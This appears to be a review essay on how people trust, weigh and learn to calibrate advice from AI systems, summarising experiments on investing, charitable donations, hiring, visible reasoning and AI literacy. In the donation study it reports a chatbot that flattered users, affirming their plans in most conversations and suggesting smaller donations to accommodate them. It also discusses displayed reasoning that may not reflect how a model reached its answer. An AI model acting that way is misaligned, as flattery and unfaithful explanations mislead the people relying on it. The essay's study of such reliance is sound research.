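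People's beliefs about an AI's accuracy also carry over from one kind of work to another. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who thought the AI was 10 percentage points more accurate at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks in the simulation were unrelated, but a real model that does well at one task is often better than average at others, so some carry-over makes sense.

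Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule required. If the AI's answer should have lowered their estimate by 10 points, they lowered it by about 5. The calculation used people's own forecasts of how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so they changed their estimates less than their own forecasts implied.

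Slow updating can prolong a bad first impression. In the earlier example, an easy failure reduced someone's belief in the system's ability to 11%. Bringing it back above 50% would take five easy successes, or about ten if each had half the effect. Someone who stops using the system won't see those successes. Dreyfuss and Raux make the same point about people who never adopt AI, since they get no evidence that could correct their pessimism.

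Misplaced trust can persist even after an AI makes repeated errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed scientific reasoning questions with AI assistants. Those who learned the right answers became harder for an unreliable assistant to persuade, but after four consecutive errors it still persuaded them 61% of the time. They rated the assistants' accuracy fairly sensibly, so many seem to have known the assistant was unreliable and accepted its arguments anyway.

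Biswas and colleagues didn't vary how absurd the errors were, so their result may be compatible with the strong reaction to Dewey's strange answers. People may react too little to most mistakes and still treat an absurd one as more telling than a sensible one.

### Do people and AI still find different things hard?

The mathematics results come from a 2023 model, and AI has improved a lot since then. If newer models fail only where people do, human projection is no longer a problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. People got 90.8% right on the original questions, from which the researchers made the other versions. The best models are therefore at least as accurate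 as a typical person on these questions.

But people and the models fail at different things. In the larger set of questions from which the researchers drew the exam, people were least accurate on mathematics and algorithms (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). In the final exam, the models were more accurate on mathematics and algorithms (98%) than on vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was easy for people but hard for the models.

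The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the correlation doesn't describe everything people ask AI. It does show that how hard a question is for people can still be a misleading guide to how hard it is for AI. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while GPT-5.5 got 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

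Tasks that don't involve pictures can also differ in difficulty for people and AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) pooled studies of language models that mark pupils' short answers, and found that agreement between human markers didn't predict how well the models did. Human difficulty may be of some use in mathematics, where *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of 0.34 between how hard people rated problems and how hard they were for a group of language models. Someone who used these ratings to predict model difficulty would do better than chance, but would often be wrong.

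### From an absurd mistake to "it understands nothing"

People who see an AI miscount the mugs in a picture may think that anyone who understood the picture would count them correctly. They may then conclude that the AI doesn't understand pictures, or that it doesn't understand anything, which would confirm what many already believe about machines.

If a person fails at an easy task, it is often right to infer that they would fail at harder ones, because human abilities tend to go together. An adult who can't count six mugs probably can't do calculus either. The same inference fails badly for AI. Kelly and colleagues contrast AI's elementary errors with the formally verified progress it has helped mathematicians make on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

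One mistake isn't enough to support even the narrower conclusion that the AI can't do this kind of task. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in groups of four that differed only in details such as names or layout. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a group, it usually failed only one of the four and got the other three right on all six tries. A model that lacked the ability should have failed most of the group.

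Some of these failures were also too consistent to be careless slips. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, almost always got a question either right on every try or wrong on every try. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. A mistake can therefore be a good sign that the AI will get that exact question wrong again, but it can be a poor guide to how the AI will do on a similar one.

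The cause of a mistake matters too. About 73% of wrong answers in the exam came from misperceiving an image. Someone who misreads a chart without their glasses may still understand charts well. Similarly, a parent who asks about car seats and gets advice on baby food can fairly conclude that Dewey misunderstood the question, but not that its advice on car seats is bad, since humans have checked that advice.

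Some mistakes are better evidence of a lack of understanding than others. In 8% of wrong answers, the models solved a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one, or accepted a false premise. If an AI gives the textbook answer to a riddle after someone has changed the crucial detail, its correct answers to the original may come from memory rather than reasoning. But people make such mistakes too. When the researchers asked about an event that had never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

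An AI's mistakes are the strongest evidence that it lacks understanding when it fails repeatedly, fails when someone rewords the question, and fails at related tasks, and when poor image recognition or a misread question can't explain the failures. Even then, the conclusion should cover only those tasks, and only what the AI can do, not whether it has an inner grasp of meaning.

A single absurd mistake can still justify checking an AI's work. Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time on single tries, but it had only an 80.5% chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times each. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that how an AI fails matters as well as how often, because people find it hard to work with systems whose failures they can't anticipate. People can use such a system for a great deal if they check each answer, but if they leave it to work alone, it may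 make mistakes that no person would think to look for.

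## Do people act on what they say about AI's limits?

Someone who has seen a chatbot miscount coffee mugs may say that AI understands nothing and that they would rather ask a person, yet still follow an AI's advice when they get it. In the experiments on moral advice, people rated a philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but whether the advice was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how much it influenced them. Other experiments have recorded both what people say about human and AI advisers and what they do with the advice, often with real money at stake.

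### Preferring a human but following either

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Antipov (2026) describes the experiments in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"), an article for a Russian news site. Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose the human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI, and could change the amount. They could win or lose real money.

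In all three experiments, AI advice changed people's investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser, but they were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations.

Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports the same pattern in two studies with 716 people. These studies may be among the three mentioned above. A poster with the same title, by Musso and Kappes, gives some of the figures. In the first study, the average preference was 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The average weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between human and AI advisers.

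The average preference of 56.78 is close to indifference, and a preference that weak might change the weight people give to advice by too little for the study to detect. People with strong preferences did give more weight to advice from the source they favoured. The poster's conclusion that "preferences barely matter" is therefore fair for the average participant but not for those with strong preferences.

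People's intentions to take advice predicted their behaviour better than their preferences between human and AI advice did. This makes sense because someone can prefer a human's advice and still intend to listen carefully to an AI's.

Giving both advisers equal weight doesn't show that people relied on either one the right amount. Antipov notes that the researchers didn't test whether the AI's recommendations were accurate or profitable. By the formula for the best weight, 0.43 is right when the adviser's error variance is about a third larger than the person's own. It is too low for a more accurate adviser and too high for a less accurate one, whether human or AI.

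### Choosing an adviser and weighing advice

In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) found a larger gap between which adviser people chose and whose advice they followed. The three experiments involved 1,176 people, again with money at stake. Participants received investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's advice more often and were more satisfied with it. But when people in one experiment could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

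Merkle suggests that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations, so they don't anticipate how much they will like them. The experiments with GPT-4 and the *New York Times* ethics columnist fit this explanation. People who had seen no advice mostly preferred a human expert, but those who read both answers, correctly labelled, picked the human's only slightly more often than the AI's.

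Seeing interim results on their investments weakened people's preference for the AI's advice. Merkle argues that the results distracted them from the quality of the recommendations. Good investment advice can lose money for a while, so someone who judges an adviser by early results may abandon a good one.

These experiments suggest that beliefs about machines affect which adviser people choose more than how much weight they give the advice. People choosing an adviser have little to go on except their beliefs about each source, but once they have a recommendation, they can judge that too. This is an inference, since neither team changed people's beliefs and measured the effect on both decisions. It also can't hold everywhere, because Logg and colleagues found that labelling advice as an algorithm's could by itself increase the weight people gave it.

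If the inference is right, experiments that assign people an adviser will miss part of the accuracy people lose because of their beliefs. Suppose a person's own estimates and a human adviser's both have an error variance of 9, while an AI's have an error variance of 4. All the errors are independent and average zero, and the person gives any adviser's estimate a weight of 0.43.

| What the person does | Error variance of the final estimate |
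|---|---|
| Consults the human, weight 0.43 | 4.59 |
| Consults the AI, weight 0.43 | 3.66 |
| Consults the AI, best weight (0.69) | 2.77 |

Choosing the human adds about 0.9 to the variance, and giving the AI's advice the wrong weight would add about another 0.9. An experiment that assigned advisers at random would show only that this person treats human and AI advice alike.

### Higher ratings but similar donations

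People can also think highly of an AI adviser without behaving any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity, the Against Malaria Foundation, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the split in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest got no advice. The researchers told people truthfully which kind of adviser they had.

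People rated the AI as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random person advised by the AI would rate their adviser as more trustworthy than a random person advised by a human about 74% of the time. People also found the AI more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with their initial opinion and reassure them about it. However, donations didn't differ significantly.

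| | AI adviser | Human adviser | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Average words from the adviser | 525 | 64.5 | – |
| Advisers who suggested an amount | 63.9% | 33.3% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's actions | 87% | 47% | – |

Maier and colleagues think that donations were similar partly because the advisers suggested almost the same amounts. When the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. It suggested far less in conversation, and the researchers think this is because it accommodated the user's point of view.

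Among people who got advice, the amount they first had in mind accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in what they finally chose to give. An adviser that mostly endorses people's existing plans gives them little to follow or reject, so the result doesn't show that people admired the AI's advice and then ignored it. They may have admired it because it agreed with them. With both kinds of adviser, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative.

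The study also doesn't rule out an effect on donations. People advised by the AI gave £4.60 less on average than people without advice. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about £2.90, so the AI could have reduced donations by as much as £10 without the study detecting it. Only 64% of those who chatted with a human believed that they had, but the donation results were the same when the researchers left out the doubters.

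People's opinions and behaviour can also differ when they judge someone else's decision. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Leib and colleagues on how people judge others who behaved selfishly after getting advice. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI affected how responsible the advised person seemed, but not how much others would pay to punish them.

### When people know the source and follow it anyway

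A label can fail to change behaviour because people don't notice it. In a German experiment reported in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026), labelling a short text about nutrition as AI-written made little difference to how people rated it. But only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it had mentioned a source, so the result is weak evidence of how people treat advice they know came from an AI.

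Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Of those who saw a label, 92.0% believed it.

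The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. However, believing that an AI wrote something is different from believing that AI has poor judgement, and calling the model an expert may have offset any doubts. Readers could also assess the arguments themselves, as they could with the reasons in the experiments on moral advice.

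Following an argument one finds convincing isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) used a task that had a better answer. They asked 694 professionals who screen job applications to read a job offer and evaluate two invented CVs, one of which suited the job better. Some participants also saw a recommendation from an algorithm or a human expert, which sometimes favoured the less suitable candidate.

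The recruiters trusted the human expert's recommendations more than the algorithm's. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had therefore expected bad human recommendations to have more influence than bad algorithmic ones. Instead, recruiters who saw a bad recommendation from the algorithm favoured the unsuitable candidate over the suitable one.

Here people over-relied on AI even though their stated attitude would suggest the opposite. The finding rests on a single pair of CVs, so it doesn't show how often recruiters make this mistake. But it supports Antipov's warning, drawn from the investment experiments, that being sceptical of AI may not protect people from being manipulated by it. A survey that found widespread distrust of hiring software would be poor evidence that recruiters were catching the software's errors.

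### When people do act on their preference for humans

Other research suggests that people's preference for human advice is strongest when they have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people deciding whether to accept a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated the recommendation showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated an AI's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

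This is almost the reverse of the investment experiments, where people said they preferred a human but used both kinds of advice equally. The type of decision may explain some of the difference. The meta-analysis found a weaker preference for humans when a decision had little personal relevance, and an investment game is less personal than a health plan. "Accepting a recommendation" can also mean choosing whose advice to take, which would fit the idea that beliefs matter most when people make that choice.

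But people sometimes favour human involvement even after they have received an AI's advice. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a savings bank's customers followed investment advice more when a human and an AI had produced it together than when an AI had produced it alone. The result deserves weight against the online experiments because it comes from a real bank. The experiment doesn't show how customers would have treated advice from a human alone.

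Maier and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Babin and Chauhan that used economic games. People preferred human advice, and it led them to behave more generously toward others than AI advice did. Human and AI advice therefore do not always influence people equally. The evidence fits the more limited claim that a mild preference for humans is a poor predictor of how people will use AI advice on an impersonal matter with small stakes.

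### Low expectations or plain dislike?

Someone who turns down an AI adviser may expect bad advice, or may just not want to deal with a machine. Antoniou calls the first belief-based partiality and the second preference-based partiality, and uses a model to show how they differ.

In the model, a person sees an answer and knows whether a human or an algorithm gave it. They start with an expectation of how good answers from that source are, and adjust it according to how good this answer looks. They accept the answer if its expected quality is at least as great as their distaste for the source. With normally distributed uncertainty, the rule is:

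accept if (1 − k) × expected quality of the source + k × apparent quality of the answer ≥ distaste for the source

Here k runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the evidence about the answer becomes clearer. The person judges entirely by the source when k is 0, and their expectations no longer matter when it reaches 1. The distaste does not depend on k.

Suppose Ann and Ben are considering an answer from an AI, on a quality scale where 0 is just good enough for someone with no distaste for using AI to accept. The answer looks like a 1. Ann has no distaste for using AI but expects its answers to average −2. Ben correctly expects them to average 1 but has a distaste of 1.5.

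| | Ann (low expectations) | Ben (distaste) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear evidence (k = 0.5) | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5, rejects | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, rejects |
| Clear evidence (k = 0.9) | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, accepts | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, rejects |

When the evidence is unclear, Ann and Ben behave the same way, so asking them whether they would use the AI wouldn't show how they differ. Clear evidence changes Ann's decision by correcting her mistaken belief about the AI. Ben was already right about the AI, so the evidence can't change his decision. He would accept an answer only if it were good enough to outweigh his distaste for AI, or if he came to dislike AI less.

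This is why correcting people's beliefs can remove only belief-based aversion. Someone with both kinds of aversion may start using an AI after learning that it is better than they thought. But they would still dislike using it, and would go back to a human if the AI's advantage became small enough.

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, distinguish objections to AI's performance from objections of principle. Someone who thinks no machine should decide on parole, however accurate, objects on principle. In Bigman and Gray's experiment, some of the people who chose a doctor over a much more successful computer may have had such an objection, though others may not have believed the success rates they were given.

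Aversion to AI advice can come from beliefs about its quality or from distaste, and the two are hard to separate in practice. Antoniou's model implies that aversion comes from beliefs if it appears when people are unsure of the advice's quality and disappears when they have good information about it. If the aversion remains, the cause could be distaste or distrust of that information.

Antoniou's own experiment found no aversion to AI, so it couldn't identify a source. Participants judged whether answers to five economic questions were correct, and were told that either human economists or AI chatbots had written them. They didn't systematically favour the humans. Low expectations of AI and a preference for using it could in theory cancel out, but Antoniou found no sign of this. The participants were also only evaluating answers, and the American Marketing Association's meta-analysis found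 no significant preference for humans in that situation.

Another possible explanation for the investment experiments is that people dislike seeking out an AI but don't mind using its advice once they have it. Antipov, Musso and Kappes think people can dislike the technology for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice. If so, the preference for a human adviser may not come from a belief about accuracy that people forget when the advice arrives.

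The distinction also affects whether turning down an AI is a mistake. Ann would regret her decision if she knew how good the AI was. Ben might not, because he gives up some quality to avoid something he dislikes, much as people pay more to use a shop they like. He makes a mistake only if he underestimates how much quality he is giving up.

### Following advice without gaining from it

People who do follow an AI's advice may not end up better off. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a study in which most of the language models tested recommended more cautious portfolios than professional advisers did. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility, and it could cost an investor up to £42,000 for every £100,000 invested over 20 years. But human advisers' fees cancelled out much of their advantage, so the choice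 of adviser may matter less than that figure suggests.

Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, found that an AI assistant helped investors diversify. An American wealth management platform introduced the assistant, which was based on ChatGPT and Gemini, in November 2024, and Baldinger linked people's questions and the AI's answers to their trades. Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return lost through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified investors.

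These findings are compatible because they compare AI with different alternatives. An overcautious portfolio may be worse than a professional's but still better than a few stocks someone picked alone. For someone who prefers human advice but can't afford it, the relevant comparison is therefore between the AI and their own judgement.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found that taking such advice did not improve people's well-being. Maier and colleagues cite the study as evidence that many people say they follow chatbots' advice. Advice can be easy to follow because it requires little, or because it recommends what the person already planned to do. The second explanation is plausible because the AI in the donation experiment affirmed people's actions in 87% of conversations. People who follow such advice may feel well advised but act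 much as they would have without it.

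## Can mistaken beliefs be corrected so that reliance improves?

People who turn down an AI because they wrongly expect bad advice should, in principle, change their minds when they see good evidence. Researchers have changed how people judge or use AI by describing a task as objective, presenting the AI as an impersonal "black box", or letting people read its ethical advice. But it is easier to change how much people use an AI than to get them to use it in the right cases.

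### More trust or better discrimination?

An intervention improves calibration only if it raises people's use of good advice more than their use of bad advice. Suppose someone answering yes-or-no questions follows 60% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. One intervention makes them more trusting, so they follow 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Another makes them more discerning, so they follow 70% and 30%. The table shows how often they answer correctly.

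| How often the AI is right | Before | With more trust | With better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 56% | 70% |

If the AI gets a share q of questions right, and people become d percentage points more likely to follow both its good and its bad advice, their accuracy changes by (2q − 1) × d points. More trust therefore helps only if the AI is right more than half the time, while getting better at telling good advice from bad helps in every row. Both interventions have the same result in the top row, so higher accuracy alone doesn't show that people have become better at spotting errors.

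The test can mislead when people already follow nearly all good advice, because more trust then mostly leads them to follow more bad advice. This can happen even if they distinguish good advice from bad as well as they did before.

In a used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants judged whether cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct advice people followed from 67.8% to 77.4%, but it also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from 56.2% to 64.6%. Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, almost entirely because people agreed with the AI more often.

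The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed. But the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right just as often when the verdicts disagreed.

Raees and Papangelis wouldn't count always following an accurate system as appropriate reliance, because it doesn't involve telling correct advice from incorrect. That standard is demanding, since people who can't tell the two apart do best by copying an AI that is more accurate than they are. In the car experiment, copying would have scored 75%. More trust can therefore be a good remedy for under-reliance, but it becomes a problem if people extend that trust to a task the AI does badly.

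### A short lesson on what AI is

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested whether a video of less than five minutes could change people's beliefs about language models. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. All three explained how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines, describing how they generate text; one as tools, describing what they are useful for; and one as potential companions with intentions of their own.

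Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than everyone else for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 versus 1.62), but not for physiological ones. Even after this video, most people rated language models low on emotion. The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings.

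Seeing more mind in language models didn't make people trust them more. Trust in the models' output averaged 4.31 among people who watched the companion video and 4.77 among those who watched the tool video.

Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people who used language models no more than once or twice a week. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities. This time participants also answered eight factual questions, such as whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. An invented AI called Theta suggested an answer to each. Half of its answers were right, and half of both the right and the wrong answers contradicted themselves.

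The videos made no detectable difference to overall reliance. People agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time in every group. But those who watched the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers and 87% of the consistent ones, compared with 62% and 85% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting language models as machines may help people stay vigilant.

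It is unclear whether this was an improvement. Theta's self-contradictory answers were right as often as its consistent ones, and participants were about 45% accurate with either kind. The researchers also didn't test whether any video changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Outside the experiment, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, so the habit may be more useful than these results can show.

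People were generally poor at spotting Theta's errors. They agreed with it about 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, perhaps because many of the wrong answers matched what people already believed.

In an exploratory analysis, people who credited language models with more cognitive capacities agreed with Theta more often. Ratings of emotional capacities had no detectable link with agreement. These results are correlational, but they suggest that changing people's beliefs about whether machines can feel would have little effect on how much they rely on AI for facts.

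### Showing people how an algorithm performs

An algorithm's track record is more relevant to judging its advice than a general account of what AI is. But people may overreact to the mistakes they see in that record. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) says that people are especially averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen that its mistakes are smaller than those humans make.

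*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found a more sensible response to feedback. People abandoned an AI when its previous error was larger than the one they expected from a human, but not when it was the same size as a human forecaster's. They therefore judged the AI against the alternative, as calibrated reliance requires, although a single past error is weak evidence about either forecaster.

People may judge algorithms harshly partly because they believe that people learn from their mistakes and machines don't. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether seeing an algorithm improve would help. In their experiment, 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre, with a bonus for accuracy. Some first watched an adviser make eight practice forecasts, which either got steadily better or didn't. Others practised alone and met the adviser only in the final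 round. The table shows the average weight of advice in that round.

| Adviser | Not seen before | Seen, without improvement | Seen, with improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction software | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Industry expert | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

People gave the software much less weight after watching it make errors without improving, but not significantly less if it had improved. They preferred the improving software even though its bad start gave it a larger average error over the practice rounds (6.3%, compared with 5.5%). By the last practice round, both versions were off by about 4.5%.

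That preference was probably reasonable, since recent errors are a better guide to a system that is still learning. People in a pretest were off by 5.5% on average. If errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best weight to give the advice is about 0.59 for software that is now off by 4.6%, and 0.50 for software that is consistently off by 5.5%. By this rough estimate, people gave the improving software about the right weight and the consistent software somewhat too little.

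The experiment doesn't show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. Both versions of the software made errors in practice, but the researchers measured reliance on only one piece of advice per person.

Other research on AI's ability to learn has similar limits. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) reports seven studies in which, according to a summary from The Living Library, showing people that an algorithm can learn from past mistakes made them trust it more and made them more likely to prefer its predictions to a human's. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preference for humans shrank when both humans and AI were improving, in fields from tattoo design to law. Trust and preference could also rise for an algorithm that gives bad advice, so these results don't show that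 reliance improved.

*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) comes closer to testing calibration because its five studies, with 1,167 people, included advice of varying accuracy. Once accuracy passed a certain threshold, further improvements increased use more if the algorithm had a "learning" label, so the label seems to have made people more responsive to quality among fairly accurate algorithms. But the label also raised use in general, so a company could benefit from putting it on a poor product.

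### Explanations and conversation

A track record shows how often an AI is right, but not whether it is right this time. Explanations might help people judge that. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which people made numerical estimates with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and some could ask for one. People gave the advice more weight when they saw an explanation or could interact with ChatGPT.

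People gave the advice less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be of lower quality. This is a better sign than a general rise in trust, but people respond to the quality an explanation implies, and an AI can explain a wrong answer confidently.

Some studies measure only part of what is needed to show that reliance improved. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning reduced under-reliance on correct AI suggestions, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. People who trusted the AI more across the board would also reject fewer correct suggestions, so this result alone can't show that people became better at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

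Evidence can also make people more sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists the claims in an AI's answer to a scholarly question with the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted language models less when using the interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance didn't differ detectably. Limited time may be one reason, since several participants made few edits to the AI's text.

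### When a chatbot shows its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. This text may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, although it looks as if it does.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that the display can lead people to defer to AI for bad reasons. Their argument runs as follows:

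1. Steps such as "I revise that assumption" resemble human thinking, so they make the AI look like something that reasons.
2. This makes it seem possible to leave a difficult judgement to the AI.
3. People will actually defer if they also think the AI knows more or reasons better than they do.
4. If the steps don't show how the AI reached its answer, they are poor grounds for thinking so.

Seeing an AI as humanlike isn't enough to make people defer to it, since people don't ask just any human to calculate a dose of medicine. Lack and colleagues say that showing a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily make people defer more, and that even an accurate account of that reasoning might not help them reject a wrong answer. They would discourage people from asking models to justify their answers and have AI literacy courses warn against it.

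*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several ways of displaying AI answers to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
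|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning steps | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the steps | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning steps increased acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so reliance improved. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning steps make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Arguments for and against improved reliance about as much, and they reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, which matters if a wrong answer would be harmful.

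But with only 25 people per display, chance could explain even the largest differences in the last column, so the results neither confirm the worry about visible reasoning nor show that visible reasoning is safe.

Participants also accepted more answers, but judged them less accurately, when they found the steps convincing. When they thought the steps helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Poor reasoning may therefore be a useful sign that an answer is wrong, while plausible reasoning is weaker evidence that it is right.

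People can heed such a warning only if they notice the flaw. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people an AI's moral judgement of a scene, with reasoning that was either sound or contained a deliberate error. People reported an error in 69.0% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% where it invented a detail, but in only 39.4% where it left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases where the reasoning was sound.

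Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds of people reporting an error by about two fifths, but it didn't detectably change how much they trusted the AI. People did trust flawed reasoning less (average ratings of 2.22 to 2.86 out of 7) than sound reasoning (3.23).

### What should AI literacy courses teach?

Teachers can tell people what AI can't do or show them how to find out. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends teaching people about AI's capabilities and limits. It also suggests plain reports of how a model is likely to behave, because most people can't tell what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own questions.

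Facts about what AI can't do go out of date quickly. A student who learned in early 2025 that AI forecasters were far behind professionals would probably have under-relied on them a year later. Advice about how to draw conclusions lasts longer. One example is a warning not to assume that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for AI.

Checking an AI's performance avoids the problem of outdated facts, as long as people repeat the check when the model changes. Suppose someone tests an AI on ten questions from their own work whose answers they know, and decides to use it if it gets at least eight right. An AI that is right 90% of the time will pass 93% of the time, compared with 68% for one that is right 80% of the time and 17% for one that is right 60% of the time. Ten questions can therefore be too few to detect small differences. The person also needs to know how well they would do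 without the AI.

People can use such a check to decide which tasks to give an AI, but not to identify which of its answers are wrong. The check is also hard to apply to sympathy or moral advice, where there may be no agreed answers.

People learn less about an AI's accuracy from everyday experience than from checking it deliberately. *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*, by Ihlbrock, describes research by Francis de Véricourt and colleagues on why people who override a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Where the right answer eventually becomes known, people can reduce this problem by writing down the AI's advice even when they reject it, then comparing its accuracy with that of their own judgement.

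Evidence on AI literacy is mixed. People who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, so teaching them more might reduce their use of both good and bad advice. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026), a survey of students, found that among those with higher AI literacy, dependence on AI was associated with a smaller boost in confidence, but heavier use was associated with a larger perceived gain in originality. Both differences were small. The survey measured students' own perceptions and did not test any teaching, so it can't show what effect a course would have.

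The video experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to a trial of teaching, because it randomly assigned people to lessons and then gave them both right and wrong answers. But its lessons covered what language models are, and it measured their effects only immediately afterwards. A more useful trial would teach one group facts about a model's current limits and teach another group to test the model on their own tasks. Some months later, it would give both groups good and bad advice from a newer model.
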